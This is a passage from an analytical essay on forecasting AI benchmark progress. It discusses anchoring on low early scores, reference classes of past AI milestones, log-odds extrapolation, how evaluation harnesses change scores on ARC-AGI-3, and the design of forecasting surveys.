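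The definition also affects the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent dates. Its 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and, if so, a median date of 2050 for that agreement. Superforecasters gave 2047. Some of the delay may come from the time it would take the panel to agree. Researchers in Grace's surveys answered a different question, so these dates cannot show whether researchers have become more or less optimistic.

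### Why an underestimate is not proof of anchoring

Suppose a benchmark score stands at 7 percent. Over the next year, there is an 80 percent chance that small improvements raise it to 10 and a 20 percent chance that a new method raises it to 50. The correct median forecast is 10. A forecaster who gives it will be exactly right four times out of five, and the fifth time will look as wrong as the people who predicted 12.7 percent on MATH. To judge the forecaster, we would need the probability they gave to a score of 50 as well as their median. We would also need many separate cases, because one new method or model can raise several scores at once.

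Slow past progress also leads forecasters to expect small gains. The score on the MATH benchmark had hardly changed when Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions, so someone who knew only that trend, and not the 6.9 percent score, would also have expected a small gain.

Forecasters may also doubt that anyone will publish a high score. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people had given for their computer-security forecasts. Many thought that companies would avoid reporting good results because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. They were wrong, but a forecast that was low for this reason does not show that the forecaster underestimated the models.

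The revenue forecast is perhaps the clearest reason for caution. Its g was 0.44, lower than for any of the five benchmarks in the same survey. By 2024 these companies' revenue had been doubling or tripling each year, and many respondents extended that growth, but revenue then grew nearly fivefold. People can therefore underestimate progress even when there was no early failure.

### Two tests that could separate them

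Researchers could look for anchoring in existing forecasts by comparing many benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, let R be the result, F the forecast, S the starting score and T the yearly gain before the forecast. They would then fit

R − F = a + bS + cT

to all of them. If forecasters were only extending slow trends, T should account for their errors and b should be close to zero. If a low starting score held forecasts down by itself, b should be negative, because the underestimates would be larger for low scores than for high ones with the same past trend.

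For example, suppose two benchmarks stand at 10 and 50. Both gained 5 points in the past year, and both will gain 20 in the next. Someone who extends the trend predicts 15 and 55, which is 15 points too low on each. If forecasters instead predict 12 and 55, they are 18 points too low on the first and 15 on the second. The trends were identical, so they cannot explain the extra 3 points of error on the first benchmark.

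This test has a weakness near the top of the scale. Nobody can underestimate a score by more than 5 points if it starts at 95, which could make b negative without any anchoring. Replacing each score p with ln(p / (100 − p)) would reduce this problem by stretching the scale near 0 and 100. It would not account for anything forecasters may know about a low-scoring benchmark that T leaves out, such as that its makers chose problems current methods could not solve.

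The forecasts described here are too few to show reliably how low starting scores affect forecast errors, and their errors differ widely. The starting score on MATH was 6.9 percent, and the forecast was 37.6 points too low. The starting score on FrontierMath was 2 percent, and the forecast was less than a point too low. Prieto had more benchmark questions but compared errors by category, crowd size and forecast length, not by starting score.

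A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer, and a forecasting survey could include one by varying which true starting figure people see first. OSWorld would have suited this well at the end of 2024. GPT-4 had scored 12.24 percent when the benchmark came out in April, and the best system had since reached 24.5. Half the respondents would see the first figure at the top of the page and half the second, with both figures in the table below. If the first group's median forecast was 55 percent and the second's 60, then

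w = (60 − 55) / (24.5 − 12.24) ≈ 0.41

Both figures would be real scores, so forecasters would have no reason to dismiss them as irrelevant.

One participant in Steinhardt's contest, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, pointed out that Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question and guessed that this had lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants. It may have, but everyone on Hypermind saw the display, so there was no comparison group.

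The 2025 survey came closer to an experiment by accident, because OpenAI announced a model called o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. OpenAI said that o3 had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was below o3's reported score and about 30 points below the final result. The median forecast after it was about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also guessed too high, expecting in May 2025 that the score would go clearly above 50 percent by the end of the year.

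Forecasts rose by about 40 points when the starting score rose by 23, and ended up too high. The comparison can't measure w, because respondents were not randomly assigned to answer late and the announcement was important news as well as a new starting score. But it shows little sign of under-updating. Whatever effect the 2 percent score had on earlier forecasts, people who learned of a better result a few weeks later quickly abandoned it.

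## Methods for correcting a forecast for early results

A forecaster who suspects that a poor early result has made an estimate too low can check by comparing the result with other first attempts, forecasting from the rate of improvement, testing the machine in a better set-up, or changing how she asks people for their forecasts. Each method can go wrong, sometimes by making the forecast too high.

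### Past first attempts as a reference class

A reference class is a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one. For a machine that has just done badly, the cases are other machines' first attempts at things people can do. The procedure is:

1. Decide what counts as a comparable first attempt before looking up how any of them turned out.
2. Collect the cases from lists made at the time, such as contest entries or a funder's grants, so that forgotten projects get in.
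3. Record how many years each one took to reach human level. If it never did, record how many years have passed so far.
4. Use the median as the starting estimate and the spread as a guide to how uncertain it is.

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, has published dates for six tasks.

| Task | Start | Top or expert human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006 | 49 |
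| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | by 1987, beginner | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, beginner | 2018 | 21 |
| Detecting an eye disease | 1996, nearly expert | 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015 | 3 |

The median time to cross the human range is about 26 years, but the dates behind it are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Its end date is the year when the program Rybka got a higher rating than Garry Kasparov. Using Deep Blue's 1997 match victory instead would give 40 years. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) based the starting level on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. His end date is a 5–0 win over one strong professional,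 which doesn't show that the program was superhuman. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could say only that Go programs had passed beginners by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its standard for untrained performance on five people.

Work on detecting diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease, began with a good result. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye doctors on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. Doctors averaged 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4 and 83.5. Three later programs scored 86 and 77, 97 and 59, and 94 and 72. All three did worse than the first if we add the two figures, though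 the comparison is loose because the programs worked on different photographs. Google's program reached 97.5 and 93.4 in late 2016. Johnson puts the delay at about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. Anyone who expected expert performance to follow soon after the 1996 result would have forecast it much too early.

A duration can also reflect how much attention researchers gave a task. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's draughts program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which calls its own data somewhat unreliable, Nealey did not win that title until four years later. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that retellings exaggerated the win until people thought draughts was solved, and that researchers largely ignored the game for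 more than 25 years. Much of the 38 years in the table may therefore be due to neglect rather than difficulty.

The worst problem is that all six tasks ended in success. Suppose we add four invented tasks on which machines have worked for 50 years without reaching human level. Nobody knows how long those will take, but we know it is more than 50 years, which is enough to put them at the end of the list:

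3, 20, 21, 30, 38, 49, 50+, 50+, 50+, 50+

The median now falls between 38 and 49 years, at about 44 instead of 26. Leaving out the failures would have made the forecast 18 years too early.

The table includes only finished tasks, so it leaves out recent ones that are slow. AI Impacts published most of these studies in 2020, when a task that started in 1998 could have finished only if it took 22 years or less. The times in the table fall from 49 years for a task that started in 1957 to 3 years for one that started in 2012. Progress probably did speed up, but these six cases would look much the same if it hadn't.

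Enlarging the sample is hard. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index to these studies, lists only five of them and describes itself as a stub. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to cover more tasks but changed course, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody can date when those programs passed a beginner.

The choice of class matters even more than its size. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems' scores become too high to tell them apart. (Language models drafted most of this RAND Corporation report, and researchers checked it.) So a forecaster looking at a low score on a new benchmark can defend a starting estimate of 26 years, based on the games, or two years, based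 on the benchmarks. A benchmark for language models is more like other such benchmarks than like draughts, but the benchmarks people remember are mostly those that machines went on to master. A careful forecaster would give both estimates and explain the weight given to each.

### Forecasting from the rate

The simplest way to stop relying on one score is to use two. Suppose a system scored 5 percent on a test six months ago and scores 20 percent today. A forecaster who repeats the last score will predict 20 percent in another six months, while one who extends a straight line through both scores will add 15 points and predict 35 percent.

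A straight-line forecast can't hold for long, because it passes 100 percent in less than three years. Test scores more often follow an S-shaped curve. If a test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, the score of a steadily improving system will rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Log-odds turn that curve into a straight line. The odds of a right answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

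L = ln(p / (1 − p))

At a score of 5 percent, the odds are 1 to 19 and L is −2.94. At 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4 and L is −1.39. L has risen by about 1.56 in six months, so the forecaster adds 1.56 again and gets 0.17, which converts to a score of 54 percent. The same calculation works without logarithms. The odds rose by a factor of 4.75, and multiplying 1/4 by 4.75 gives odds of about 1.19 to 1.

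| Months from now | Last score repeated | Straight line | Log-odds | Log-odds with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 35% | 54% | 50% |
| 12 | 20% | 50% | 85% | 71% |
| 18 | 20% | 65% | 96% | 78% |

The last column shows the effect of flawed questions. If a fifth of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a perfect system can score only about 80 percent. To allow for this, the forecaster divides each score by 0.8 before calculating the odds and multiplies by 0.8 at the end. The two curves are only 4 points apart after six months, but 18 points apart after eighteen. The forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the first scores and has to find it by checking the questions. Some people who overestimated the 2025 coding result had argued that scores rise fast once they reach the steep part of the curve.

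Other scales have maximum scores too. The machine-learning benchmark in that survey combines seven tasks, each with its own maximum, and those maximums average 1.82. Epoch AI found that some people had forecast a score above 1.82, probably because they never considered the limit.

The method also assumes that progress will continue at the same rate, and two scores aren't enough to tell whether it has started to slow. If the system gains only half as much in log-odds over the next six months, it will reach 35 percent, the same as the straight-line forecast.

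When the first score is low, luck can change the forecast a lot. On a test of 100 questions, 5 percent means five right answers, and a system with the same ability could easily have got three or seven. A first score of 3 percent would give a forecast of 67 percent, and 7 percent would give 45 percent. The method fails if the first score is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Researchers have tested this kind of curve on real results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a version that uses only the models at the frontier. If x is a model's release date, this means leaving out any model that did worse than an earlier one. The researchers then fit

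score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

which is a straight line in log-odds with slope a. They checked the method on six older benchmarks by predicting results that they already had, before forecasting scores on tests of programming, computer security and machine-learning research.

In a shorter-range test, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), researchers predicted how well AI agents would be doing after 12 hours on a task from their scores after 2 and 4 hours. Their S-curve was

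S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway to it, and β controls the steepness. Two scores can't determine three unknowns, so the researchers took typical values from other tasks of the same kind, which in effect added a reference class to the rate. Half of the predictions were within 10.9 percent of the true score. A different curve, based on repeated attempts at a problem, did about equally well. But the calculation covers only the 248 cases with scores above zero, so it can't show how the method handles an agent that never gets started.

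A curve that fits early results well can still predict later ones badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted an S-curve to a language model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, during the first 80,000 steps of training. The curve fitted those scores well, but its prediction for 1.4 million steps was about 11 percentage points too high. On another common-sense test, the prediction was only about 2 points too low. The paper presents finer measures as more promising, such as how often the model's top guesses include the word an expert would have written next. Such a measure can improve while the test score is still near zero, so it is useful where log-odds are weakest.

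OpenAI's recent models show how well the log-odds method can work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 percent for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the same step in log-odds gives a forecast of 64 percent for the next major model, while a straight-line forecast gives 15 percent. That model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such a match is easy to find afterwards, though, and there was no strong reason to expect equal steps from one model to the next.

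### How much of the weakness belongs to the set-up

Evaluators test language models through other software, called a harness, which passes the models questions and controls what information they retain. A low score may be due to the harness. To check, a forecaster needs scores for the same model on the same questions in several harnesses, including one that the model's developers would choose.

OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games in July 2026 because its score seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing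 it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI wanted its model to look good, but its explanation is specific and other people can repeat the test.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. People can solve all of the games, but most waste some actions, so 100 percent is above the ordinary human standard. A forecaster who compared 13.3 with 100 would have thought the model was much further behind than one who compared 38.3 with 48.

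ARC Prize, which designed the games, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long records, using features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the model did before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
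|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The commonly quoted figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels. The change of harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so better software did not just add a fixed amount to the score. Measured in odds, the two settings improved GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of 4, while the change of harness improved Astra's by a factor of about 42 at maximum effort. Forecasters therefore could not have used Sol's factor to correct Astra's result.

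Simpler changes can also have a large effect. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for a version of GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on a harder set. The next year Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after training, including better prompts and access to tools. They estimated that most of these techniques helped as much as training the model with at least five times as much computation. A forecaster who sees a weak first score should therefore ask how long people have spent trying to improve it.

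This correction misleads forecasters who apply it to only one of the scores they are comparing. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7, which is still a very large gain. Someone who put 7.8 and 99.9 into the log-odds formula would count the change of harness as progress in the model, and would expect the next model to gain as much again.

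Researchers can also give a machine too much help. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built tools for each game, such as one for finding a way through a maze. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results as the work of the model and its tools together. Whether those results should count depends on the forecast. They should if the question is what companies will be able to automate, because that calls for the best available set-up, but a bet on a leaderboard should follow the leaderboard's rules.

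### Changing how forecasters are asked

An organiser can also try to weaken the anchor by changing the questionnaire, for example by describing the test and asking for a forecast before showing anyone the current score. The forecaster then sees the score, gives a second forecast and explains the change. If the first forecasts are much higher than the second, the organiser at least knows how much seeing the score lowered them.

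Nobody seems to have tested starting blind with AI researchers in a controlled experiment, and it could easily backfire. The current score is useful evidence, and a forecaster who has already written down a number may stick to that number instead of adjusting for the score. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people moved their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence required. If forecasters did the same, starting blind would anchor them on their own guess instead of the score.

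Better evidence supports asking people to argue against the anchor. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a used car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned a price and asked what the car was worth. The price influenced these experts much less when they first had to say what was wrong with that price. This fits the sentencing experiments, since the question makes people look for arguments that the anchor did not bring to mind. The organiser of a forecast could ask for three reasons why a machine's first score might be a poor guide to next year's. But that request also invites forecasters to explain away an informative score, so it would be fairer to ask half of them for reasons why the weakness might last.

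Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can move estimates for advanced AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, an organiser can ask for the year by which something has a 50 percent chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen by 2040. Asking both helps to reveal confusion, because someone who gives 2045 as the even-odds year and then a 60 percent chance by 2040 has contradicted herself and can reconsider. If two groups disagree, the average will fall between their answers, but it may not be more accurate.

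The organiser must also give everyone the same facts. Several weeks after the 2025 survey opened, the best programming score shown on its page changed from 55 to 71.7 percent, and Epoch AI found that some people still reasoned from the 55 percent figure. Printing a date beside each score and asking early respondents to look again would have taken very little effort.

Feedback takes longer but has a good record in other fields. In forecasting tournaments about world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 percent over a year. The training covered several of the habits described here, such as starting from comparable cases, and forecasters then saw how they had scored. An improvement of that size is useful but would not have made the 2021 forecast for MATH accurate. AI benchmarks suit this kind of practice because many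 questions have an answer within months. Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence can't be checked that soon, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses. People who get feedback from only one surprising year may also just learn to raise every forecast by 20 points.

### Over-correction

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. Within about six months, the record in the Standard harness was 62.7 percent. The designers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games, but Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

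Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and says that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. A few cases like this don't show that every low score will soon be followed by a high one, because people choose which benchmarks to talk about partly because the scores rose. Suppose that 100 tests start below 5 percent and that 30 of them pass 80 percent within two years. If the press writes about 28 of those 30 and only 12 of the other 70, a reader will think that scores rise this quickly on 70 percent of hard tests, when the true figure is 30 percent.

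*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the broadest count, found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were largely saturated, a less dramatic result than the famous examples. The proportion was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Even this sample leaves out many slow cases, because most of the benchmarks came from company reports and had to appear there at least five times to be included. Companies have little reason to keep reporting a test on which their models score almost nothing.

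Their measure also counts some failures as saturation. It takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divides it by the statistical uncertainty to get R, and calculates

saturation = exp(−R²)

so that 1 means the top models are impossible to tell apart. On a test with 400 questions, scores of 90 and 88 percent give a saturation of 0.96. Scores of 10 and 8 percent give 0.95. Akhtar and colleagues know this, and use the word stagnation for models that are stuck together well below a test's ceiling, but they say the two are often difficult to distinguish in practice. So the 29 benchmarks are not 29 tests that machines have mastered.

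Some scores stayed low for years. François Chollet published the first ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in 2019. GPT-3 scored zero on it in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only about 5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then passed 75 percent that December. A forecaster who assumed in 2020 that hard tests are solved in two years would have been about as wrong as one who assumed in 2024 that ARC would never be solved. Slow progress on Cyc and on the video game Montezuma's Revenge also disappointed people who expected rapid improvement.

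The researchers of the 1960s also made the mistake of learning only from success. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period, according to which the young scientists believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range of only 1972 to 1989, though he added that it might not happen within a century. Danny Hillis, who joined MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory as a student in 1974, found it growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. He recalled that a few years later the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that."

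Today's forecasters have better data than Good had, with many more tests and years of past scores. But a forecaster who counts every strong result as progress and blames every weak one on a poor harness, an old model or a slow start has made the forecast impossible to disprove. One remedy is to write down beforehand which results would be disappointing and how much they would change the forecast.

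Take the system that went from 5 to 20 percent. Suppose that in a reference class that includes failures, six out of ten such systems kept improving at the same rate and four stalled. The forecaster expects 54 percent in six months if progress continues and perhaps 25 if it stalls, so her average forecast is

0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 25 ≈ 42 percent

She also decides that a score below 30 would have a probability of 10 percent if progress were continuing and 80 percent if it had stalled. If the system then scores 27, the odds that progress is continuing fall from 6 to 4 to

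(6/4) × (0.10/0.80) ≈ 0.19

or a probability of about 16 percent. The 27 is much stronger evidence of a stall than the original 5 percent was, although it is the highest score the system has ever had.
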